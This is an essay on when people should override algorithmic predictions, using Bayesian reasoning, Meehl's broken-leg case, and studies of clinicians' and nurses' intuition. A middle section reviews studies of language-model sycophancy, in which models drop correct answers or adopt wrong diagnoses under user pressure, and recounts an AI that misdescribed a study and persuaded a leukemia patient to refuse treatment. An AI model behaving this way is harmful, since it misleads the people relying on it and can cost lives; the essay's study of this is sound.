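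Some philosophers deny that AI systems can be epistemic authorities. Andrea Ferrario, Alberto Termine and Alessandro Facchini argue in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that these systems lack. They think a person who has properly integrated an AI into their work can form a hybrid with it that can be both an expert and an authority. Kerasidou and Kerasidou argue in *Epistemic authority and medical AI* (2026) that medicine looks for causes as well as accurate correlations. Until medicine finds a way to accommodate this difference, they would treat medical AI as one more tool for doctors.

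On the other side, *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites Rico Hauswald's view that AI can be an authority in a functional sense, because people depend on its superior knowledge much as they depend on an expert's. *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (Majszak and Sartori, 2026) argues that AI can be a source of authority without being an expert, and that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

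Whether an algorithm understands its subject makes little difference to someone deciding whether to override it. A parent should usually trust a thermometer over their own hand, even though the thermometer doesn't understand fever. The track-record argument uses only error rates, and the double-counting argument requires only that the system has made good use of the evidence.

The point about causes does matter for choosing a treatment. Jones's 75% might be an accurate forecast of how he will do in therapy, even if 70% of patients like him would recover without it. A doctor could accept the forecast and still doubt that therapy is worth the trouble.

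### Sorting reasons by where they come from

Much of the dispute goes away once we separate shared information from private information. Let Y be the outcome, X the shared information and R the probability that the system reports. Suppose the system uses X fully, so that R is the correct probability of Y given X. Then

P(Y given R and X) = P(Y given R) = R.

The first expression equals R because R is already the probability given X. The second also equals R, because everyone with a particular value of R has that same chance given their own X, so the group as a whole does too. Once you know R, reviewing X can't improve the estimate. But if V is private information, P(Y given R and V) can be higher or lower than R.

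In an invented example, a system estimates the chance that an emergency patient has a blood clot in the lung. It uses the patient's pulse, oxygen level, age, prescriptions and other data, and it recommends a scan if the chance is 15% or higher. It estimates a 10% chance for each of 1,000 patients who have been prescribed blood thinners, so it recommends no scan for any of them.

| Patients given a 10% chance | Number | Number with a clot | Share with a clot |
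|---|---|---|---|
| Fast pulse | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| Normal pulse | 600 | 60 | 10% |
| Stopped taking the blood thinner | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Still taking the blood thinner | 950 | 80 | 8.4% |

A doctor notices that one of these patients has a fast pulse and wants to scan him. A fast pulse does make a clot more likely, but the system has already raised his estimate because of it, so the doctor would be counting it twice. His estimate is 10%, the same as that of a patient with a normal pulse, because his other readings are more reassuring.

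Then the patient's wife mentions that he stopped taking his tablets two weeks ago. The system knows about the prescription but not about this. Among patients with the same 10% estimate who have stopped, 40% have a clot, so the doctor should order the scan, provided that what the wife says is true. (How strong the evidence for such a fact has to be is a separate question.)

Both sides can accept this. Grundmann and Hexsel don't ask the doctor to ignore evidence that the authority never considered. Supporters of the total evidence view can agree that a fast pulse deserves no extra weight once the estimate includes it. Lackey herself concluded in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016) that we should neither always add our reasons to an authority's nor always let the authority's reasons replace ours. The remaining disagreements are mostly about understanding and keeping one's own skills, and they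 rarely affect whether this patient should have a scan.

Shared facts can still matter to the doctor in two cases. The first is when a private fact changes what a shared fact means. If she learns that another patient has been taking a friend's beta blockers, which slow the heart, his normal pulse is less reassuring, and she is right to consider it again. The second is when the screen doesn't show the probability, which the equation depends on. If it shows only "no scan", the patient could be at 1% or at 14%, and the shared readings can help her judge which.

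### When a score wastes what it has

The equation also fails if the system makes poor use of X, as crude scores often do. Burgess gave each of his 21 facts about a parolee the same weight, although some surely mattered more than others. Suppose a score counts two favorable facts, and people with exactly one of them succeed 70% of the time. If those with only the first succeed 80% of the time and an equally large group with only the second succeeds 60% of the time, the score still gives both groups 70%. Someone who knows about the difference should estimate a chance above 70% for the first group and below 70% for the second, even without any private information.

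People who have the same facts as an algorithm are sometimes right to disagree with it, but they have to know how its score goes wrong. The judges who saw the Goldberg Rule's answers had the same profiles as the rule, and they would still have done better to copy it. Checking past cases is a safer way to find a score's errors. Suppose that 18% of the patients with a fast pulse who were given a 10% chance of a clot turned out to have one. If there were enough of these patients to rule out luck, the system has been giving the pulse too little weight. That gives the doctor a reason to scan the next such patient and the hospital a reason to fix the system.

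## Testing a fact the system lacks

People can state some of their private information in a sentence, such as "the patient stopped his tablets", "the applicant is about to lose her job" or "the professor is in a cast". Facts like these are the easiest reasons for an override to check, because someone else can verify them and anyone can work out roughly how strong they would have to be to justify overriding the system.

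### Whether the system already has the fact

The first thing to check is the system's list of inputs, but a listed input can be out of date. If a bank's credit model has a field for the applicant's employer and she changed jobs last week, the model lacks her new employer until somebody updates the record.

A system can also pick up a fact through a stand-in, an input that tends to change with it. Suppose a loan officer learns that an applicant lost her job in April. One in ten applicants has recently lost a job. Of those, 20% default, compared with 5% of the others. The model has no field for job loss, but it receives her bank transactions, which show that her salary stopped arriving in May. It gives her a 15% chance of default. Among past applicants with the same estimate, those who had lost a job defaulted 16% of the time. The estimate therefore already reflects her job loss, through the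 missing salary.

If the bank has no such records, the officer can consider what the inputs would look like if the fact were true. A job lost in April would show up as missing pay deposits by May, but a job that ends next Friday wouldn't show up yet. If the system is a language model, the officer can search the notes it was given, though finding the fact there shows only that the model could have used it.

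### Meehl's four marks

In his 1957 paper Meehl asked what makes the broken leg such a good reason to ignore the equation. He found four features that clinicians' reasons often lack:

- It is an objective fact that anyone can check, with an X-ray if necessary.
- Its link to the outcome is nearly certain, and a great many people have observed it.
- It works the same way across other categories. A cast keeps a professor at home whether he is young or old, and whether or not he loves westerns.
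- The prediction needs no doubtful theory. Nobody has to understand the professor's personality to see that he won't be going out.

Suppose a staff member doubts that Jones will respond to therapy, because he is too dependent on his mother. Two clinicians could interview him and disagree about whether he is dependent at all. Nobody has counted how often dependent patients with his score respond to therapy. Dependence might make one patient cling to his therapist and keep every appointment, and make another drop out as soon as his mother objects. The prediction also relies on a theory of why therapy works. The doubt may still be correct, but it fails on all four counts, so the staff can't give it the weight they would give a cast. For such reasons, Meehl thought the staff should overrule the formula "very, very seldom".

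The colleague who knows that Jones is moving to another city next month has a much stronger case for overriding the recommendation. A phone call can confirm the move, and in 1957 moving away would have ended therapy for almost any patient. The move is weaker evidence today because Jones could continue therapy by video.

A theory about one's own case can easily feel like a broken leg. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) retells the story of Joe Riley, an elderly man with chronic lymphocytic leukemia. In 2025 an AI convinced him that he had a rare complication, Richter's, and that the treatment his oncologist recommended would make him worse. Riley was rejecting a doctor's advice rather than a formula's, but the same criteria apply. His claim to have Richter's was of the right kind, because doctors can check for it with a biopsy, but it was false. The claim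 that the treatment would harm him had even less support. The AI had inaccurately described the study it cited, and two of the doctors who wrote the study contradicted the AI. Riley still refused treatment, and by the time he relented it was too late to save him.

### How strong the fact has to be

Meehl's marks pick out facts so strong that nobody needs to measure them. For anything weaker, the person needs at least a rough likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the fact is if the outcome will happen than if it won't. The calculation is easiest in odds. The standard rule, which *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses as its benchmark for rational updating, is

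odds after the fact = odds before the fact × likelihood ratio.

Jones's 75% chance of responding is odds of 3 to 1. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, the clinic should treat him as long as the odds are better than 1 to 1. A fact can therefore reverse the recommendation only if it is more than three times as common among patients who won't respond as among those who will, which means a likelihood ratio below 1/3.

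Of a hundred patients with a 75% forecast, 75 will respond and 25 won't. Suppose the staff would have a particular doubt about 15 of the 25 who won't respond (60%). That doubt justifies turning patients away only if the staff would have it about fewer than 15 of the 75 who will respond (20%). Staff who remember the failures they predicted may never have counted how often they worried about patients who did well.

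The ratio has to come from cases with the same score. Among all the bank's applicants, recent job loss is about 3.6 times as common in those who default as in those who repay. If the loan officer converted the model's 15% estimate to odds and multiplied them by that ratio, she would get a probability of about 39% instead of the correct 16%. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) makes the same point about AI forecasters, which over-count evidence if they treat each new item as independent of the earlier ones.

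How strong the fact must be depends on how bad each error is relative to the other. If turning away a good candidate is three times as bad as wasting a course of therapy, the threshold is 25% and the likelihood ratio has to be below 1/9. If wasting a course is twice as bad as turning away a good candidate, the threshold is 67% and a ratio below 2/3 is enough. The professor's cast would pass the test under almost any weighting of the two errors. If one in a hundred professors with a 90% forecast and a hip cast still went to the cinema, the ratio would be about 1/900.

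The emergency patient who stopped taking his blood thinner shows that a fact can justify an override even when it is much less conclusive than a broken leg. Only 40% of patients like him had a clot, but that was well above the 15% threshold for a scan. Stopping the drug had a likelihood ratio of 6, and a ratio of about 1.6 would have been enough to raise his estimate from 10% to the threshold.

The doctor doesn't even need to be sure that his wife is right. If she is wrong and he is still taking the tablets, his chance of a clot is 8.4%. If r is the probability that she is right, the scan is worthwhile when

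0.40 × r + 0.084 × (1 − r) > 0.15,

which means when r is above about 21%. A doctor who demanded proof before ordering the scan would be asking for far too much. For the opposite decision, such as cancelling a scan that the system recommends, she might reasonably want to see the empty pill bottle or the pharmacy record, because a mistake could kill the patient.

### How many exceptions there can be

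A "broken leg" is a rare, decisive fact that the formula lacks, so a clinic that finds one in every third patient is misusing the term. If the formula is calibrated, the clinic can calculate the largest possible number of exceptions.

Say the staff flag a share f of the patients with a 75% forecast, and a share q of the flagged patients would respond to therapy. The flagged patients who wouldn't respond make up f × (1 − q) of the total. Only 25% of all these patients fail to respond, so f × (1 − q) can't be more than 0.25, and

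f ≤ 0.25 / (1 − q).

If none of the flagged patients would respond, the staff can flag at most 25% of the group. If 10% would respond, the limit is about 28%. The staff could reach these limits only if every unflagged patient responded. If 85% of the unflagged patients respond, which would already be impressive, and 10% of the flagged ones do, the limit falls to about 13%.

The formula can also be used to calculate the minimum share of flagged patients who would have responded, given how many the staff flag. If the staff flag 40% of these patients, at least 37.5% of the flagged ones would have responded. If they flag more than half, most of the patients they turn away would have responded, even if each case seemed convincing in the meeting.

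Even a small number of flags can do harm if too many are false alarms. Suppose real exceptions respond 10% of the time and false alarms respond 75% of the time, like anyone else with that forecast. If a share r of the flags are real, the response rate among flagged patients is

0.10 × r + 0.75 × (1 − r).

With equal costs, turning them away pays only if this is below 50%, so r has to be above about 38%. (Strictly, patients who aren't exceptions respond a little more often than 75%, because the average includes the exceptions. If one patient in twenty is an exception, the figure rises to about 42%.)

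The staff could be wrong about most of their flags and still come out ahead, but 38% is hard to reach because real exceptions are rare. Suppose 50 of a thousand patients with a 75% forecast are real exceptions. Skilled staff might spot 40 of the 50 and wrongly flag only 10% of the other patients. They would still raise 95 false alarms, so only 30% of their flags would be real, and about 58% of the patients they turned away would have responded.

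The table shows how the standard changes with the costs.

| Turning away a good candidate, compared with wasting a course | Threshold for treatment | Likelihood ratio needed to reverse a 75% forecast | Share of flags that must be real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three times as bad | 25% | Below 1/9 | Above 77% |
| Equally bad | 50% | Below 1/3 | Above 38% |
| Half as bad | 67% | Below 2/3 | Above 13% |

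This is a good argument for Meehl's "very, very seldom", and it doesn't require a low opinion of clinicians. The staff in the example have useful information about who the exceptions are, but they do worse than the algorithm because they act on every suspicion. If they turned away only patients whose moves or other plans they had confirmed by phone, they would miss many exceptions but raise very few false alarms.

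### Telling the system and asking again

A person who uses a fixed formula has to do this arithmetic alone. With a conversational AI, the person can follow Lange's suggestion and give it the fact, which the model can then weigh with the rest of the chart. For example, stopping a blood thinner probably matters more for a patient who was taking it because of an earlier clot than for one who was taking it for an irregular heartbeat, and the doctor may not have a table that separates the two cases.

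But models also change their answers to agree with a user who has told them nothing new, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. A changed answer is informative only if the model would have been less likely to change it in response to a mistaken or irrelevant remark. Otherwise the new answer just repeats the doctor's own opinion.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested four small open models in two conditions. In one, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. In the other, the user supplied a reference note with real evidence. Averaged over four sets of questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave up 70.5% of its correct answers under pressure and corrected 60.7% of its wrong answers when it had the note, so a user can learn almost nothing from seeing it change an answer. Qwen3-8B was more selective, giving up 17.1% of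 its correct answers and correcting 53.7% of its wrong ones. All four models made fewer corrections when the user presented the note as a personal opinion.

Stronger models vary a great deal in how often they defer. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four commercial models exam questions along with a suggested answer that contradicted the model's own. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the suggestion 78% of the time when it came from the user and 98% when it came from a source such as a textbook or an expert. Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% and 27% of the time, respectively. Half of the suggestions corrected a wrong answer, so Opus 5 also rejected corrections it should have accepted.

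The user's false belief had about as much effect when the models were told that only a private grader would see the answer, so an attempt to please the user probably doesn't explain most of the effect. Shapira and colleagues conclude that models give way largely because they rely too heavily on what is in the prompt. They also found that disabling a thousand weights linked to sycophancy in two small open models made those models less responsive to credible sources too.

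So a model that sticks to its answers isn't necessarily a better adviser. Still, an exam question differs from a patient's history. There may be good reason to favor a model's chemistry over a user's claim about a textbook, but the model has no information about whether a man stopped taking his tablets unless someone provides it. Opus 5 may well respond better to facts of that kind than these figures suggest.

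Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, comes closer to the doctor's situation. Models estimated the probability of a statement about an everyday scene, then estimated it again after learning one further fact. In all 15 set-ups, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the estimates moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 percentage points. In 13 set-ups, they moved 2 to 9 points less when the fact began with "Someone said that". This is encouraging, since hearsay usually deserves less weight, but the data contained no correct probabilities, so the results don't show whether the estimates moved by the right amount.

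Some evidence suggests that models can change their estimates too much in response to new facts. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) describes a test in which a model had a strong initial belief and then received 25 facts in favour and 25 against. Its estimate dropped to 0.51, as if it had started with no initial belief, while calculating the estimate explicitly with Bayes' rule gave 0.74. A model that did this with the emergency patient would ignore his other, reassuring readings and treat him as a typical person who had stopped his blood thinner.

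### Pushback without facts in medicine

Manoranjan and colleagues tested nine models on 1,391 medical cases. After a model gave its diagnosis, a simulated patient insisted three times on a wrong one, without adding any symptoms or test results. On average, the models adopted the patient's diagnosis 23.2% of the time. The rate rose to 43.0% when the patient claimed to have a rare disease and a history of doctors dismissing them. Many people would make a similar case for being an exception.

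Even when the patient expressed doubt without naming a disease, the leading diagnosis changed in 65.0% of conversations. GPT-5.6 Luna adopted a plausible wrong diagnosis in only 15.7% of conversations but changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5%, often to something that neither side had proposed at first. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 10.7% and 29.5%. A doctor therefore learns very little when a system changes its answer after being told only that the doctor is unsure.

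Some newer models are much steadier. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) gave models a student's correct solution to an engineering problem, along with the student's insistence that it was wrong. Gemini 4 Argon confirmed the correct work 98.5% of the time and Claude Fable 5.1 92.5%, but GLM-5.3-Flash only 46.5%. Holding firm may be easier here than on an uncertain diagnosis, because an engineering problem has a definite answer that the model can work out again.

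The order in which a model receives real facts can also affect its answer. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, gave nine Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi models the findings in 1,050 medical cases one at a time. Changing the order of the early findings changed the outcome in 29.0% to 52.9% of cases, depending on the model. Strongly misleading findings lowered accuracy by up to 26.7 percentage points more than weakly misleading ones. The best current systems may do better than these nine, but a false fact can still do a lot of damage, so the doctor should check what the wife said, if there is time, before typing it in.

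### How to put the question

Asking a question instead of stating an opinion can reduce a chatbot's tendency to agree with the user. At the UK's AI Security Institute, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) compared questions with statements in *Ask Don't Tell*. They tried 440 variations on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and turning statements into questions reduced the models' bias towards agreement by 24%, according to Science in Parliament's *Why Asking Better Questions Can Improve AI Chatbot Answers*. "He stopped his blood thinner two weeks ago. What is his chance of a clot?" is therefore better than "I think he needs a scan because he stopped his blood thinner."

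Starting a new conversation and including the fact in the first question probably also helps. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on false medical claims in 1.2 million trials. The models gave way in 7.0% of trials when the user challenged an answer they had already given, and in 2.5% when the claim was part of the first question. SycEval, an earlier study, found the opposite, so this isn't settled. The models in Ping and colleagues' study also gave way more often to users who said they were physicians (9.0% of challenges, against 5.1% for laypeople), so the doctor loses nothing by leaving out her title.

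Starting a new conversation removes the pressure to agree, but it doesn't verify the fact, and it has a drawback when the first question contains invented evidence. In those trials, fake sources made the models more likely to accept a false claim in the first question, but less likely to accept one raised later as a challenge.

Hospitals can change the model's standing instructions. In *FIGS* (2026), instructions to hold a position under pressure and draw proportionate conclusions cut GPT-6 Astra's rate of sycophancy from 27.4% to 8.2%. But Shapira and colleagues found that when simpler instructions against sycophancy made models less likely to follow the user, the models also became less likely to follow reliable sources. A hospital that adopts such instructions should therefore test them with valid corrections as well as mistaken ones.

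The doctor can test this by asking the model for the chance of a clot without the new fact, then with it, and then with a true but irrelevant detail in its place, such as that the man's wife drove him to the hospital. If the estimate rises from 10% to 35% when she mentions the stopped tablets but stays near 10% when she mentions the drive, the model is probably responding to the tablets. If it also rises to 30% for the drive, she should ignore both answers. Repeating each version a few times, with the detail in different places, would show how much of the change is noise.

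She should also read the reasons the model gives. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives top marks to a reply that combines how plausible the diagnosis was beforehand with the direction and strength of the new evidence, without counting related findings twice. A reply that mentions the tablets but none of the readings that made the original estimate so low would not get top marks.

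Once the doctor has entered the missing fact, she can no longer override the model on the grounds that it lacks that fact. If the model has a good record with facts of this kind and still recommends against a scan, her case for an override is much weaker. But most systems were tested on their usual inputs, and few people have checked how accurate a model is after a user types in an extra sentence. Suppose the model's estimate of the chance of a clot stays at 10%, although the hospital's records show that 40% of such patients had one. If the model's explanation is that this man switched to a different blood thinner on the day he stopped the old one, and his wife confirms it, the 40% no longer applies to him. If the model gives no explanation, the doctor should order the scan.

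## Weighing a cue you cannot put into words

One of the staff felt uneasy after talking with Jones and can't fully say why. A phone call won't confirm this feeling, but people do sometimes respond to real signs that they can't describe. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he pointed out that we can recognize a face among a million others but usually can't say how. A tacit cue is whatever sets off such a response, and it may be a very good reason to override the recommendation or no reason at all.

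### How experts recognize a situation

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues studied how fire commanders decide what to do when they have no time to deliberate. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the commanders usually considered only one option, although the researchers had expected them to compare two. A commander recognizes what kind of fire he is facing, and a plausible plan comes to mind. He imagines carrying it out, adjusts it if he foresees a problem, and turns to another only if he can't make the first one work.

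Klein's *Sources of Power* (1998) describes a lieutenant who led his crew into a one-story house with a fire at the back, apparently in the kitchen. They sprayed it with water twice, and both times it roared back. They retreated a few steps, and the lieutenant began to feel that something was wrong. He ordered everyone out, though he couldn't have said why. Soon afterwards the floor where they had been standing collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he hadn't known about.

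The lieutenant put his decision down to extrasensory perception, but Klein's close questioning brought out a more ordinary explanation. The fire hadn't died down when the firefighters sprayed it, as a kitchen fire should have. The living room was too hot for a small fire at the back, and a fire that hot should have been loud, but this one was quiet because the floor muffled it. The lieutenant had noticed that the fire didn't behave like a kitchen fire before he had any idea what else it could be.

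(People remember this story partly because the floor fell in. Lieutenants who pull their crews out of houses that stay up presumably get fewer visits from psychologists.)

Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could also tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter asked them about particular cases and identified a set of cues. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which then went into a training program for new staff.

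### The two conditions

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein mostly studied people whose intuition works. They expected to disagree but settled on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition.

The first is an environment with stable cues. A building about to collapse usually gives some sign of it, and so does an infant with an infection. A share price is different, because any public sign that it was about to rise would already have raised it. The environment can still be uncertain. Good poker players lose plenty of hands, but the game has regularities they can learn.

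The second condition is that the person has had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. The feedback also must not be misleading. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early 20th-century physician who often felt that a patient on his ward was about to develop typhoid. He checked by examining the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease he had predicted.

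Confidence in an intuition isn't one of the conditions for trusting it. An intuition comes to mind as a single answer, and it feels the same whether it comes from years of practice or from a crude shortcut. People also tend to feel sure when their information is consistent, even if it is flimsy or repetitive. For example, three colleagues who each heard the same rumor about Jones will tell a consistent story about him.

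A person may also meet the conditions for one task but not for another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. A nurse may be very good at sensing that a patient will get worse tonight but have no special ability to predict whether he will still be taking his tablets next year. Her success at the first task can make her overconfident about the second.

### Doctors' gut feelings about sick children

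*Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) analyzed 3,890 consultations with acutely ill children in Belgian primary care. At the end of each consultation, before any test results, the doctor recorded whether the history and examination suggested a serious illness and, separately, whether they had a feeling that something was wrong, even if they didn't know why.

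The doctors judged 3,369 of the children not to be seriously ill, but six of these later went into hospital with a serious infection. The doctors had had a bad feeling about two of the six, and about 44 of the children who turned out to be fine. The likelihood ratio is therefore

(2 / 6) / (44 / 3,363) ≈ 25.5.

That is strong evidence by medical standards, though with only six cases the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 82. Even so, 44 of the 46 feelings were false alarms. The feeling raised the chance of a serious infection from about 0.2% to about 4%, which is enough to justify examining the child again but probably not admitting them to hospital.

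The feeling was closely linked to parents' concern that the illness was unlike any the child had had before, and to drowsiness, abnormal breathing and a history of convulsions, all of which a doctor could write down.

*What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* (Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues, 2018) found much less value in such feelings. The study followed 8,394 children who saw a doctor or nurse in England with a cough and a respiratory infection. Hospitals later admitted 1.8% of the children about whom the clinician had a bad feeling and 0.7% of the others. But after the researchers accounted for recorded signs such as wheezing and the skin drawing in around the ribs, the feeling no longer clearly predicted admission (odds ratio 1.11, with a plausible range from 0.65 to 1.89). The feeling still had a large effect on treatment, with clinicians prescribing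 antibiotics to 82% of the children who worried them and 26% of the rest.

The two studies may have measured different things. The English clinicians reported a bad feeling for 20% of the children and the Belgian doctors for 3%, so many of the English reports were probably ordinary concern about visibly ill children. Turnbull and colleagues also tried a narrower definition, closer to the Belgian one, and again found no clear link with admission, but only 242 children met that definition.

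The English result suggests that someone who overrides a system because of a feeling may be counting evidence twice, since the system may already account for the wheezing that set off the feeling. The Belgian ratio of 25.5 applies to a feeling that goes against the doctor's own assessment. Nobody measured how much the same feeling would add to the estimate of a good model that also included the drowsiness and the parents' concern.

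*Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* (2019) found that doctors' gut feelings, especially those of trainees, had limited value in an emergency department. However, a sense of reassurance about a child did predict the absence of serious bacterial infection.

### Nurses' worry

Nurses on hospital wards come close to meeting both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. They watch the same patients for hours and often find out within a day whether someone got worse. For *The fifth vital sign?* (2019), Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues asked nurses on four wards of an American hospital to rate their worry about each patient from 0 to 4, at the start of the shift and whenever it changed. They collected ratings for 31,159 patient-shifts.

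On an ordinary day, about 0.15% of patients moved to intensive care. After a rating of 3 or 4, 2.6% did, a likelihood ratio of 17.8, and after a rating of 4, 5.8% did. Reviewers who didn't know the ratings also examined 492 episodes in which a nurse had suspected deterioration, and confirmed deterioration in 77% of them. The rate was 68% for nurses in their first year and 79% for more experienced nurses, so nurses seem to develop some of the skill quite early.

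The nurses could see the patients' vital signs, so these ratings weren't based on intuition alone. Worried nurses also nearly always called a doctor or other clinician, and those calls may have led to some of the transfers that their worry appeared to predict.

Records from a hospital in São Paulo separate worry from vital signs more clearly. *Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes* (Gentil, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) examined 4,634 calls to the hospital's emergency team. In 1,263 of them, the nurse gave worry as the only reason, with no vital sign past the usual limit. Forty percent of those patients went to intensive care, compared with 50% when abnormal vital signs alone had prompted the call. The researchers suggest that worried nurses call early enough to prevent some transfers, though the figures would look the same if those patients were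 less ill. If the nurses had waited for an abnormal reading, the team would have reached many seriously ill patients later.

### Turning worry into a score

A worried nurse checks on a patient more often, and the hospital's computer records each check. The CONCERN system uses these records to estimate how worried the nurses are. It looks at how often nurses take vital signs and comment on them, when they write notes and what the notes contain, and whether they withhold a drug or give one prescribed for use as needed (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*). A statistical model combines the last 12 hours of this activity into a green, yellow or red score, which doctors and nurses see beside the patient's name.

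The researchers tested CONCERN in a trial of 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions, with each unit randomly assigned to use it or not. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 0.55% of patients died in hospital in the units that used the score, compared with 0.95% in the others, a difference of one death per 250 patients. Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* reports that the adjusted risk of death was 35.6% lower. Stays were 11.2% shorter, and unplanned transfers to intensive care were 24.9% more likely, presumably because staff acted sooner.

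The nurses in the other units must have worried about their patients too. But according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, colleagues rarely look at what nurses write in the chart, and those units had no colored score to draw attention to the nurses' concerns. The trial is therefore good evidence that nurses' behavior contains useful information and that showing it to the whole team saves lives. However, the trial can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of the training that came with it. A nurse may also check a patient more often because of a bad reading rather than a hunch.

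Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, tested whether adding charting frequency to vital signs improves predictions. They used records from intensive care units in 208 American hospitals to predict death or cardiac arrest 12 hours ahead. On a 0-to-1 scale, where catching more cases and raising fewer false alarms gives a higher score, a standard vital-signs score got 0.16, charting frequency 0.19, and the two together 0.25. The standard vital-signs score is crude, so charting frequency might add less to a better model.

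### Impressions that mislead

Job and college interviews produce strong impressions too. Jason Dana, Robyn Dawes and Nathanial Peterson, in *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* (2013), had students predict other students' grades. The predictions were more accurate when the students had only background information, such as earlier grades, than when they had also interviewed the person. In one version, the interviewees secretly followed a random rule when answering questions. The interviewers didn't seem to notice, and felt they had got to know the person at least as well as interviewers who were given honest answers.

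Kahneman had the same experience as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, where he interviewed candidates for officer training. He felt he knew each candidate and could predict how well the candidate would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He called this the illusion of validity.

Faces can influence a decision without the decision-maker realizing it. Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), trained an algorithm to predict from mugshots alone which defendants judges would jail before trial. The mugshot accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in judges' decisions. With the algorithm's help, the researchers identified two features that made jail less likely, a well-groomed appearance and a full or heavy face.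 People who knew the courts well hadn't known about either one.

Much of the influence of a defendant's face remained after the researchers accounted for the defendant's predicted risk of rearrest. A judge who thinks "something about this man worries me" could easily be responding to his grooming, although this result doesn't prove that grooming is unrelated to risk.

### What separates the nurse from the interviewer

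A nurse finds out by morning whether the patient she worried about got worse, and whether the one she didn't worry about did. An interviewer may wait a year to learn how a hire turned out, and never learns about the rejected candidates. A judge doesn't find out what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

Feedback alone isn't enough, though, since Kahneman had it and his interviews were still useless. The nurse is judging a condition the patient already has, which changes his color, breathing and behavior. But how someone will lead soldiers in two years depends on many things an hour's conversation can't reveal, so interviewers tend to answer an easier question, such as whether the candidate is impressive now.

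The Belgian doctors are an exception, because serious infections were too rare for them to have had much practice recognizing them. Only 21 of the 3,890 children had one. But Van den Bruel and colleagues cite research suggesting that gut feeling depends mostly on knowing what is normal, and a family doctor sees mildly ill children every day. The lieutenant's feeling also depended on knowing what was normal. Experience with ordinary cases can be enough to recognize an unusual one, though not to say what is wrong with it.

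The unease about Jones looks more like an interviewer's impression, because therapy takes months to work and the clinic never sees how the patients it turns away would have done in therapy. The staff should give the unease very little weight unless they can find out what it is about.

### What to do with the feeling

Suppose a hospital's system estimates that a patient has a 2% chance of needing intensive care in the next day and recommends routine checks. His nurse feels he is much sicker than the estimate suggests.

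She should first try to name what set the feeling off. Specific questions help more than general ones, so she could ask herself what has changed since she last saw him, or what would have to be different for the feeling to go away. A list can also jog her memory. *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition* describes a Dutch score for nurses' worry that covers breathing, circulation, shivering, mental state, agitation, pain, an unexpected course of illness, how the patient says he feels, and what the nurse observes. If the trigger is a pulse that the system already has, she should disregard the feeling. She should probably also disregard it if the trigger is that he reminds her of a patient who died last week.

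Next she should look for a fact that someone else can check. She might press a fingernail to see how quickly the color returns, ask his wife whether he is usually this quiet, or request a blood test. She should choose a check that could reassure her as well as alarm her.

She can also get a second opinion from someone who hasn't heard hers. "Could you take a look at the man in bed six?" is a better request than "I think bed six is going downhill." Say that a nurse on this ward worries about half of the patients who will need intensive care and a tenth of those who won't, even among patients with the same score from the system. (That is a likelihood ratio of 5, well below 17.8, because the system already uses the vital signs.)

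| Who is worried | Chance that he needs intensive care |
|---|---|
| Nobody has looked | 2% |
| First nurse only, before a second opinion | 9% |
| First nurse worried, second not | 5% |
| Both worried, independently | 34% |
| Both worried, but the second is only echoing the first | 9% |

Two nurses who react to the same pale face aren't fully independent even if they never speak, so the real figure after two worries lies between 9% and 34%. They may also share a mistake, just as two judges could both prefer a well-groomed defendant. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) proposes that algorithms learn from cases in which experts consistently agree, but warns that experts can also agree because they have the same bias.

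Finally, she should look for a step she can reverse. If hourly checks are worthwhile above 3% and intensive care above 30%, her worry alone justifies the checks, even if her colleague disagrees. Van den Bruel and colleagues similarly recommend that a gut feeling about a child should always lead to a full examination, advice from a more experienced clinician, and clear instructions to the parents about what to watch for. The lieutenant could also have reversed his order by sending his crew back in.

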